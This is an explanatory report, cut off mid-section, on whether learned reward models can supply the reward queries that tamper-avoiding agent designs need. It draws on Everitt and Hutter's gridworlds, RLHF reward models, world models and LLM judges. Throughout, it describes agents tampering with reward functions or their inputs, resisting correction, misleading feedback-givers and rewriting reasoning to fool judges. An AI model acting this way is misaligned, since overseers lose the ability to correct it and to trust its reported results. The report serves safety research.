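# Can learned reward models supply the reward queries that tamper-avoiding agents need?

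## What is query access to reward, and what is a reward model?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A capable agent may find ways to raise its reward that have nothing to do with the task, including interfering with whatever computes the reward. Several proposed agent designs remove the incentive for such interference, but they assume that the agent can find out what reward a situation would receive before it has ever been in that situation. In practice, the most commonly available source of this information is a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments.

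Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and one policy the thermostat might learn is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F. More generally, a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

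return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If the room is too cold at the first step and in range for the next two, and γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Training searches for the policy with the highest return on average.

### Intended reward, gaming and tampering

The thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but for most tasks, the function a designer manages to write differs somewhat from what the designer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward function, which scores states as the designer or user wants, from the implemented reward function, which is the program or trained network that computes the agent's reward. Training responds only to the implemented function.

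An agent can exploit the gap in two ways. Reward gaming means getting high reward from a mistake in the reward function without interfering with the process that computes the reward. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for reaching its destination and loses some for every traffic violation on a list, but the list omits tailgating. A car that tailgates to arrive faster is gaming its reward. Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing the process that computes the reward, as the car would if it altered the software that counts violations. Adding tailgating to the list would fix the first problem, but it would not stop the car from altering the software.

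An agent can tamper with its reward function, the feedback that trains that function, or the function's input. The altered violation counter is an example of the first. If people keep correcting the reward function while the agent learns, the agent might prevent a user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that increases its reward. As an example of input tampering, Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that glues a picture in front of its own camera, so that an intact reward function registers the task as finished. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for changes to the agent's objective that remove its incentive to tamper.

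### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and Hutter illustrate their designs on a small grid, in the style of the puzzle game Sokoban, where an agent moves rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in a marked goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

To make tampering possible, the grid also contains two tiles that hold the value of a diamond and the value of a rock. The implemented reward is

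R = (diamond value × diamonds in goal area) + (rock value × rocks in goal area).

Each time the agent steps on a tile that holds the reward for diamonds or rocks, that reward flips between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both rewards to what the user intends, which is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode begins with these values reversed. The agent should visit the user tile to correct them and then gather diamonds. It breaks the rules if it bypasses the user tile or steps on a tile that holds a reward.

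With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the reward per time step works out as follows.

| Values in force | Diamond only in goal area | Both rocks only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended (diamond +1, rock −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| At the start (diamond −1, rock +1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| After tampering (both +1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that finds the best policy will step once onto the diamond tile, which is enough to make both values +1, and then push everything into the goal area. It collects a reward of 3 per step, while an agent that accepted the user's correction could collect at most 1. The resulting arrangement is worth −1 under the intended reward function.

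The grid's mechanics are the same for the value tiles as for any other square. Stepping onto one counts as tampering only because the designer has decided to treat those tiles as the reward function, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledge.

In another version of the grid, the agent learns the values from feedback. The user's true values are random, and the agent can ask either an expert, who reports them correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. If the system treats all feedback as correct, the agent will usually get more reward by asking the fool.

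### Query access

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward from the environment when it reaches a state. For a state it has never reached, it can at best guess the reward from its experience elsewhere. An agent that learns the gridworld this way finds out how much reward a rock in the goal area gives by pushing one there, and finds out how the value tiles affect its later rewards by walking over them.

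Query access is the ability to obtain the reward of any chosen state without visiting it. Anyone who has the thermostat's code, for example, can enter 90°F and get a reward of 0 while the room stays at 65°F. Similarly, before making a move in the gridworld, an agent can use the reward formula and the values now on the tiles to calculate the reward for a grid with the diamond in the goal area. Agents built for current-reward optimization plan by scoring predicted future states with the current reward function, so they need to make such queries for every plan they consider.

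The query must also be in a format that the reward function accepts. If an agent predicts the future as a list of object positions but the reward function takes camera images, the agent cannot query it until another component converts the positions into images. Everitt and Hutter therefore require the function's input to match the agent's own representation of states.

### How people's comparisons become a reward model

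Many tasks have no reward formula to query. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward function in terms of the robot's sensors. A person could watch the robot and assign the rewards, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so this would be prohibitively expensive. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a limited number of human judgments, fitted a neural network to them, and used the network to supply the reward for everything the agent did.

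Human judges watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a backflip.

Language-model developers have since adopted the approach, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four responses to a prompt. People now usually choose between two. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. It takes a prompt and a response as input, and the number it outputs is the reward for that response.

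People's choices contain no numbers, so the training needs some rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength p, and puts the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), the probability becomes

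P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

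Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, the update raises r(B) and lowers r(A). For video clips, the formula uses the sum of the network's outputs over all the steps in the clip, so comparisons of whole clips still produce a reward for each step. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference between two clips is very large.

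The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both r(A) and r(B) leaves the probability at 0.73. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, and developers fix it by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, shifted the outputs to an average of zero. For language models, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. A reward of 3 for an answer to one question and 1 for an answer to another need not mean that people would rate the first answer more highly. The comparisons constrain only the differences in reward between items that people have compared, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Any other difference in the model's outputs depends on how the network happens to generalize.

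### Training and selecting with the model's scores

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers freeze the finished reward model and use it to train the policy, which is now the language model. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

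Sources define state and action differently for language models. Sun and van der Schaar treat the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. Lambert treats the entire response as one action and notes that it does not normally determine the next prompt, so an episode ends after one step. In both cases, the environment plays a much smaller role than in the gridworld, where a push changes what the agent can do later.

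Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the policy moves away from its starting point. They do so largely to limit overoptimization, in which a policy keeps gaining learned reward after the intended reward has started to fall. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form, which in simplified notation is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

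Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two differ. It is calculated by sampling responses from π and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. If every response π produces were twice as probable as before, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

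Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The system samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's examples, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system would return the first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this as a mild form of optimization and gives its KL divergence from the original policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64.

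Some training methods use no learned reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, and a growing share of language-model training uses problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use learned reward models where no such check exists. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 combined checkable problems with reward models based on preferences.

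Best-of-n selection somewhat resembles query access, since the reward model scores responses that no user will ever receive. A reward model for text returns a score for any text, and one trained on video clips or grid positions would score any clip or position, whether or not the training comparisons contained anything similar. If the reward model is the implemented reward function, its output is the implemented reward by definition, so the agent has full query access to it. But the user in the gridworld wants diamonds, so the scores must be close to the intended reward, even for states that the agent has only imagined and that nobody has compared. Are a reward model's scores for such states accurate enough to count as query access to reward?

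## Why do tamper-avoiding designs ask about states the agent has not visited?

If an agent waits until it reaches a state to find out the reward, the reward function running at that point computes it, even if the agent altered that function on the way. Under current-reward optimization, the agent instead scores the state in advance, while the original function is still running. It therefore has to score states it has not visited.

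### Planning with today's reward function

The design needs query access to the reward function and a model of the environment that predicts which state will follow each action. Everitt and Hutter describe a procedure that the agent repeats at every time step t:

1. For each policy under consideration, the agent predicts the states from the next step, t + 1, to the end of the episode, m.
2. It scores every predicted state with the reward function in force at time t and adds up the scores.
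3. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.
4. At the next time step, it looks up the reward function then in force, which may have changed, and starts again.

Let Θₖ stand for the settings of the reward function at time k, such as the values on the two tiles in the gridworld, and let R(S; Θ) be the reward that those settings give to state S. The agents then maximize

standard agent: R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

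current-reward agent: R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ)

The standard agent's total uses the settings that will apply when each state arrives, while the current-reward agent's total uses today's settings throughout.

One version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid contains one diamond and three rocks. This time, the tiles start at the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Once the objects are in place, three plans score as follows at each time step.

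| Plan | Standard agent | Current-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Push in the diamond only | 1 | 1 |
| Push in all four objects | −2 | −2 |
| Flip the rock value, then push in all four | 4 | −2 |

The standard agent chooses the last plan. It observes a reward of 4 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2. A current-reward agent predicts the same events, including the flip, but scores each rock at its current value of −1. It therefore gives the plan a score of −2 and prefers to push in the diamond alone, for a score of 1.

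To reject the last plan, the agent needs a score for a grid with all four objects in the goal area. It has never seen that grid and never will if the design works. Trying the plan would not help, because an agent that flipped the tile first would observe 4.

Generalizing from past rewards is also risky. Many agents that plan ahead learn to predict reward from the rewards they have observed, which looks much like current-reward optimization. But if an agent wanders onto the value tiles a few times, a good predictor will learn that some kinds of tampering increase reward, and the agent will then prefer plans that tamper. Everitt and Hutter consider it safest to query the current reward function directly. This may also speed up learning, since the agent only has to learn how the environment behaves.

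A designer might want the agent to keep using its original reward function even after the current one changes. The agent would then depend on a stored copy of the original, and at any moment it would optimize the version currently in its memory. Everitt and Hutter analyze this case similarly to the case where the agent uses the current reward function.

### Origins and a small experiment

Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A utility function, which plays the role of the reward function, determines what counts as useful. The program could also replace this function with one that is easier to satisfy. Schmidhuber's solution, which Everitt and Hutter date to 2007, was to evaluate simulated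 futures with the present function, so that switching to an easier one has no advantage.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that agents score possible futures with a utility function instead of maximizing a reward signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard argued that, under some usual assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function would not choose to. Everitt and Hutter brought this line of work together in 2019 and revised their analysis with co-authors in 2021.

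Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, compared the two kinds of agent in a grid based on the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid describe some of the rules, and the agent can change those rules by pushing the words. The agent is initially rewarded for collecting diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks. The standard agent quickly learned to get more reward by pushing the reward word and collecting rocks. The current-reward agent did not tamper. It collected less reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds, the task the user had set.

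The current-reward agent in this experiment learned one estimate of the number of rocks in the goal area and another of the number of diamonds, and it maximized whichever the current rule rewarded. It did not plan with an environment model. The two estimates let it apply the current rule to future states, but only because the designers knew in advance that the reward would depend on one of two things they could count. The experiment shows that the change of objective works in a case where accurate scores are easy to obtain.

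### Which path from action to reward disappears

Everitt and Hutter explain the result with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's actions, the things those actions affect, and the agent's rewards. An arrow from one item to another means the first influences the second. The agent can have both a reason and the ability to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.

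For a standard agent in the gridworld, two kinds of path lead from an action to a later reward:

action → positions of the objects → reward

action → reward settings → reward

The upper path represents earning reward the way the user wants, by moving diamonds and rocks, and the lower path represents tampering.

In the diagram for current-reward optimization, the arrow into each future reward comes from today's settings instead of later ones. Today's settings were already in place when the agent chose today's action, so no arrow runs from the action to them, and the lower path disappears. The agent could still do better if today's settings were different. For example, it could plan for a score of 4 if rocks were worth +1 now, but it has no way to make them worth that today.

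A longer path remains:

action → tomorrow's reward settings → tomorrow's action → positions of the objects → reward

Tomorrow's reward settings no longer affect the scores directly, but they still affect them indirectly, because they determine what the agent will try to do tomorrow and today's reward function scores the outcome. Whether the agent acts on this indirect effect depends on how it plans for changes to its own objective.

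### Agents that expect their objective to change

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. Suppose the function rewards both rocks and diamonds until a certain time step, and only diamonds afterwards. The agent may gather rocks and then remove them to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency (TI). Everitt and Hutter call an agent TI-aware if it accounts for such changes when planning, and TI-unaware if it ignores them.

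Suppose the user decides they want rocks after all and is about to set the rock value to +1. A TI-aware agent predicts that its own later actions will then fill the goal area with rocks. The current reward function scores that future at −2, compared with 1 if the setting doesn't change, so the agent has a reason to stop the user. A TI-unaware agent plans as if it will follow the current function for the rest of the episode. It expects a score of 1 whether or not the user changes the setting, so it has no reason to interfere.

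The TI-aware agent plans backwards from the end of the episode, one step at a time, working out the best action for every possible state under every possible setting of the reward function. It therefore needs scores for states that have not occurred and from reward functions that are not in force. The gridworld's two tiles allow only four combinations of values, but a neural network has far too many possible settings to go through.

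TI-aware agents have an incentive to preserve their reward function. This is useful against accidents and attackers, but it becomes a problem when the function is wrong and people want to correct it. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a variant of the grid in which the expert, who gives correct feedback, and the fool, who approves of everything, both chase the agent. A TI-aware agent first runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it flees only from the other.

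A TI-unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or to resist correction, but it does nothing to protect the function either. If the shortest route to the diamond crosses the rock tile, the agent will step on the tile. From the next time step, rocks count as +1, and the agent will start to gather them. A designer could add a penalty for crossing the tiles, but it is an open question whether anyone can reliably specify such penalties for more complex environments.

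The indifference can also cause irreversible harm. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent can launch a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. A TI-unaware agent launches it even if it understands that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later change the reward function accordingly, because the current function rewards every diamond. By the time the user changes the function, neither the user nor the agent can stop the process.

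The training algorithm may also make an agent TI-aware or TI-unaware without the designer intending it. SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-aware agents, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, may produce TI-unaware ones.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), between realistic agents, which anticipate the effects of changing themselves, and ignorant agents, which do not. For both, a new utility function matters only because it changes what motivates later versions of the agent. Hedonistic agents, by contrast, evaluate the future using the utility function they will have by then, as the standard agent does when it expects a reward of 4.

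### Three assumptions behind the claims

The argument from the diagrams makes three assumptions about the reward function.

A reward function is private if nothing else in the environment reacts to it. The assumption of privacy fails in games where players can read each other's source code, because an agent might have to change its reward function to obtain a good contract. The change could then be worth making even according to the agent's current reward function.

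A reward function is uninformative about transitions if its settings reveal nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Everitt and Hutter mostly consider agents that already know how the environment responds, so this assumption holds automatically. But if the value on a tile indicated which route was blocked, the agent would have a reason to read the tile later, and perhaps to make it more informative. They do not count an interest in better information as an incentive to tamper.

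Rewards are state-based if today's reward function scores only the "proper state", not the future values on the reward tiles. In the grid, the proper state is the positions of the agent and the objects. If today's function gave points for a rock tile that showed +1, the agent would have a reason to flip the tile even though it planned with today's function.

The claim that a TI-unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function assumes that rewards are private and state-based. The stronger claim that the agent has no interest at all in its future reward functions also assumes that those functions are uninformative. For a TI-aware agent, private and state-based rewards ensure that future reward functions matter only through the agent's own later actions. Even under all three assumptions, this agent has an incentive to preserve its reward function, because the function still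 affects those actions.

These claims are about tampering with the reward function, but an agent may still tamper with the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only the agent's tile and the eight around it, and the agent can cover those tiles with pictures of diamonds. If today's function takes camera images as input, it will give a high score to a predicted image full of fake diamonds.

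Hibbard's proposal addresses this case by having the agent first infer a model of the environment from its observations and then compute utility from the model. An agent that understands what it has done to its camera will predict a screen full of pictures and an empty goal area, and its utility will depend on the goal area. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent must use its present beliefs about future states, not the beliefs it will hold later, or it might gain by deceiving its future self.

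### When each state reveals only its own reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a different reason for wanting information about other states. The paper studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward, which this report calls the intended reward. The two might differ because of a software bug, a faulty sensor or tampering. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

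An agent's performance can be measured by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent has high regret in some environment. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for each environment one can construct another in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus the original, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. As a result, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

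Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider environments where only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward may still settle in a corrupt state. A more cautious agent could treat observed reward as evidence and maximize its best estimate of the true reward. Once this agent has visited every state, it will generally prefer one of them. They construct another environment with the same observations and at most two corrupt states, where the preferred state has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest. Because the observations are the same, the agent makes the same choice there. For both agents, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, which is 0.9 for ten such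 states and 0.99 for a hundred.

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it cannot use observations from other states to discover that a corrupt state's reward is falsely high. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can observe the reward of another. The information might come from stories, an expert's choices, or a person who carefully evaluates a situation the agent is not in.

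The simplest example has two states, A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. Those could be the true rewards, or both could be 0 if B is corrupt, or both could be 1 if A is corrupt. A decoupled agent can observe the rewards of both states from A and again from B. If it sees 0 for A and 1 for B each time, it can conclude that those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

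Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn all the true rewards if, for each state, it can observe that state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 10, 21 states are enough, because at least 11 of the observations must be correct, so a majority vote gives the true reward. If the agent maximizes its estimate of the true reward, its regret per step then falls to zero over time.

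Everitt and Hutter regard query access as a form of this decoupling, and decoupled approval applies a similar idea to judgments of actions. But the majority vote relies on the corruption depending on where the agent is when it observes, not on which state it asks about. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues suggest that mistaken human evaluations probably call for different assumptions. A reward model has the same problem. If it overrates a state, it will do so wherever the agent queries from, and 21 queries will return the same wrong score.

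### What the queries must satisfy

A reward function for a current-reward agent must meet five conditions, whether it is written by hand or trained on human judgments.

- It must cover every state that the agent's plans could reach. This includes the results of bad plans, since the agent in the grid can only reject the plan to push in all four objects if it can get a score for the outcome.
- The scores must be accurate enough to put the plans in the right order. In the grid, overrating the four-object outcome by more than 3 would make it look better than the diamond alone. A correct reward function will not prevent this if the agent mispredicts the state, and Hibbard warns in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the environment model carry over into the utility computed from it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ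 by more than a small amount, but every one of their examples violates that assumption.
- The agent must not be able to influence the function it queries. Current-reward optimization ensures this only for the action the agent is now choosing, and an earlier action may already have changed today's function. If human feedback trains the function, the feedback needs protection too. One proposal is to train on the feedback that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.
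- The scores must not depend on future reward settings. If the system waited until each state arrived before scoring it, the plan to flip the rock value would again be worth 4.
- The inputs must match the agent's predictions. Besides accepting the format, the function has to locate the actual rocks and diamonds in a predicted state, as opposed to pictures of them. An agent's representation may change as it learns, in which case the reward function has to be updated along with it.

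## What can a trained reward model actually be asked?

A reward model accepts one kind of input, such as video frames or a prompt with a response. To use it to evaluate a future, an agent must predict that future and then express the prediction in that form.

### One query from start to finish

Robotics researchers already build systems that do this. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm's policy without moving the arm. The system starts from one camera image and an instruction, such as to put an eggplant into a blue sink. The policy outputs actions, and a world model, a network trained on recordings of real robots, generates the video frames that should follow. After up to 40 steps, the system sends a sample of the frames to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. GPT-4o returns 1 if the frames show the finished task and 0 otherwise.

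Sharma and colleagues use these scores to train the policy. A current-reward agent would use them to choose between plans, but the query is the same. The scores can be accurate enough to be useful. On a real robot arm, the trained policy put the eggplant into the sink in 72% of attempts, compared with 4% for the policy it started from. When the task was closing a drawer, both policies succeeded 62% of the time.

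The query can go wrong before it reaches the reward model, because the world model may predict the wrong future. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a generated video of a successful grasp next to a recording of the real robot failing. A reward model that judges the generated video correctly will report a success that would never happen. The world model's errors accumulate over a long prediction because it generates each new stretch of video from its own earlier frames. *VLAW* (2026) gives one reason these errors tend to be optimistic: the training recordings are mostly successful demonstrations.

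*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this error separately from any error in a reward model by having people judge whether the task succeeded in videos generated from 240 sequences of robot actions. It then compared the resulting success rates with those in a simulator. The baseline world model's success rates were off by an average of 12.92 percentage points, and it often showed completed tasks where the grasp had failed. An improved world model reduced the error to 7.08 points. Even a perfect reward model would have produced these errors if it had judged the same videos.

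A policy trained inside a world model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit this by using another network to rate how hallucinated each stretch of video is and adjusting the reward accordingly. Everitt and Hutter expect such exploitation to be less harmful than reward tampering, because a policy that relies on false predictions will usually just be ineffective in the real environment.

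The next stage converts the prediction into the reward model's format. In *World-Gymnast* this is simple, since the world model produces frames and GPT-4o accepts them. But the system passes on only some of the frames, so if the arm knocks over a glass and the glass rolls out of view between two of those frames, the score cannot reflect it. An agent that predicts object positions or internal vectors needs a more complex conversion, which can go wrong in more ways.

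Finally, the reward model may misjudge an accurate input, or its scores may be too coarse. Sharma and colleagues' training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight score 0, the group provides no training signal, and the algorithm discards it. A planning agent whose eight plans all scored 0 also could not use the scores to identify which plan comes closest to success or which does the most damage.

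### Four kinds of input

Reward models differ in what they receive, and therefore in what can mislead them.

| Input | What it contains | Why the score can be wrong even if the model judges the input well |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Exact positions of objects | The real world differs from the simulator |
| Camera observation | Images | The images do not show the real scene |
| Belief state | The agent's internal summary of its experience | The agent's beliefs are false |
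| Text | A prompt and a response, or a transcript of actions and tool results | The text is false or leaves something out |

Simulator states are the easiest to query, because a program can place the objects anywhere and read off their positions. But Sharma and colleagues note that building a simulator for each new scene takes a lot of work. They also trained a policy in a simulator containing copies of their test scenes. In three of four tasks on the real arm, it did worse than the policy trained on generated video.

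### Scoring text about an outcome

A reward model for language computes R(x, y), where x is a prompt and y a response. If a software agent reports that it has backed up a database, the same report to the same prompt gets the same score whether or not the backup exists. Two differently worded reports of the same backup may also get different scores. This matters little when the user wants the text itself, such as a poem or an explanation, but it matters more when the text is only evidence about the outcome of something the agent has done or plans to do.

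The same problem affects questions about hypothetical states. Suppose an agent wants to know how bad it would be if a dam failed, so it enters a description of the flood as a response. The model was trained on which responses people preferred as answers to a prompt, so it may give a high score to a clear and accurate account of a catastrophe. Those comparisons also don't fix a zero point for each prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. An agent that compares plans should therefore enter them all as responses to the same prompt.

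A transcript of an agent using tools contains more evidence, because it includes the commands the agent ran and their results. It often also includes the agent's reasoning, which can mislead a model acting as judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the reasoning in 800 transcripts of web tasks and left the actions and observations unchanged. The rewrites raised the rate at which judges accepted failed attempts by up to 90%.

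### Reasoning models and step-level models

An ordinary reward model processes its input once and outputs a number. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) estimates the number of arithmetic operations as 2 × the number of parameters × the number of input tokens, which is about 16 trillion for a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 1,000 tokens. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), four models of about that size took between 1.7 and 3.9 seconds to score 64 responses on one graphics processor, or roughly 0.03 to 0.06 seconds per response.

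Reasoning reward models, also called generative reward models, write an evaluation before they give a score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) prompts a language model to define criteria, evaluate each response against them and score it from 0 to 10. A scalar reward model then processes the responses and this evaluation. Its final layer computes each response's reward from the model's internal state just before that response's written score.

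The main advantage for an agent that queries rewards for hypothetical states is that a designer can write the question. The designer could instruct the model to rate how good the flood would be for the people in the valley, instead of how well the response describes it, though the model would still have only the text to judge from.

Writing the evaluation takes time. *Think Twice* (2025) reports 9.5 seconds per query for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters and 0.015 seconds for an ordinary model with 7 billion. If an agent scored 1,000 predicted states one after another, the ordinary model would take 15 seconds and the reasoning model more than two and a half hours. The gap depends on the design. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one comparison in which the generative model took only about five times as long.

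The survey suggests using a fast model to filter the candidates and saving the reasoning model for uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a single model that writes out its reasoning only when its internal signals indicate uncertainty. Both approaches save time, but if the fast first pass confidently scores a plan too low, that plan may never get a closer evaluation.

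Step-level models, usually called process reward models, score the intermediate steps of a response, with or without scoring the final result. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that they may need several passes through the network and are difficult to train. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), the model scores each sentence in a chain of reasoning 1 if the source text supports it and −1 otherwise. Policies trained on these scores began producing sentences that were correct but added no information, so the researchers added a penalty based on each sentence's similarity to earlier ones.

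A step-level score can show where a written plan goes wrong. A current-reward agent similarly maximizes a sum with one term per time step. But step-level scores here rate pieces of text, and a sentence can be correct without describing the state of the world at that point in the plan.

### Predicting the reward signal or serving as the objective

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper distinguishes a network that predicts the reward an agent will observe from a reward function that is the agent's current objective. The two can have the same architecture, and they can give the same scores until the agent first experiences tampering.

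After the agent in the gridworld flips the rock value, it observes a reward of 4, although the reward function in force before the flip still assigns −2 to the same arrangement. A network trained to predict observed rewards should output 4 here, which is a correct prediction. Further training on such experience only strengthens the prediction that tampering increases reward.

A reward model trained in the usual way for reinforcement learning from human feedback falls on the side of the objective. It is trained to predict people's choices, not the rewards the agent received, and its output is the reward. Someone who watches a clip of an agent flipping the tile can mark it as the worse clip, however much reward the agent collected. Training therefore doesn't push the model to score tampering highly, although it may still do so by mistake.

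This can change if developers train a smaller, faster network to imitate the reward model's logged scores and let the agent plan with the copy. If the agent has ever tampered with those scores, the copy will learn to predict the tampered ones.

It can also change without a copy, because a reward model predicts what people will choose. If developers keep training it on feedback collected while the agent acts, and the agent misleads the people giving it, the model will learn that misleading behaviour wins approval. The fool in the gridworld, who reports +1 for everything, is a simple case.

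### Tampering with the input

An intact reward model can also receive false information. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists camera-angle tricks and rewritten software tests as ways for agents to interfere with the channels people use to oversee them.

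The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper explains why tampering with the reward function's input is harder to prevent than tampering with the function itself. An implemented reward function is "arbitrarily queryable" because it takes a string of bits, and anyone who has the program can enter any string. The link between the world and those bits can't be queried as freely, because its input is a state of the world. A designer can give a reward model any image, but to find out what the camera would show if the table were clean, someone must clean the table or rely on a world model.

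In principle, an agent could treat the camera the way current-reward optimization treats the reward function. It would score each predicted future by what the camera as it is now, with nothing stuck to its lens, would show. The 2019 paper does not recommend this, because the relationship between the world and an observation is usually very complex and outside the designer's control.

A reward function can also take the full history of actions and observations as input. In the 2021 version of the grid with fake diamonds, the agent sees only four tiles, and each visit to a special tile covers one of them with a picture of a diamond. The latest image may show four diamonds, but the history also includes the visits to the special tile. Everitt and Hutter show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that rewards only that policy, though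 they acknowledge that programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A tool-use transcript is also a history, so a reward model that reads it could give a low score to an agent that rewrote a test before passing it.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

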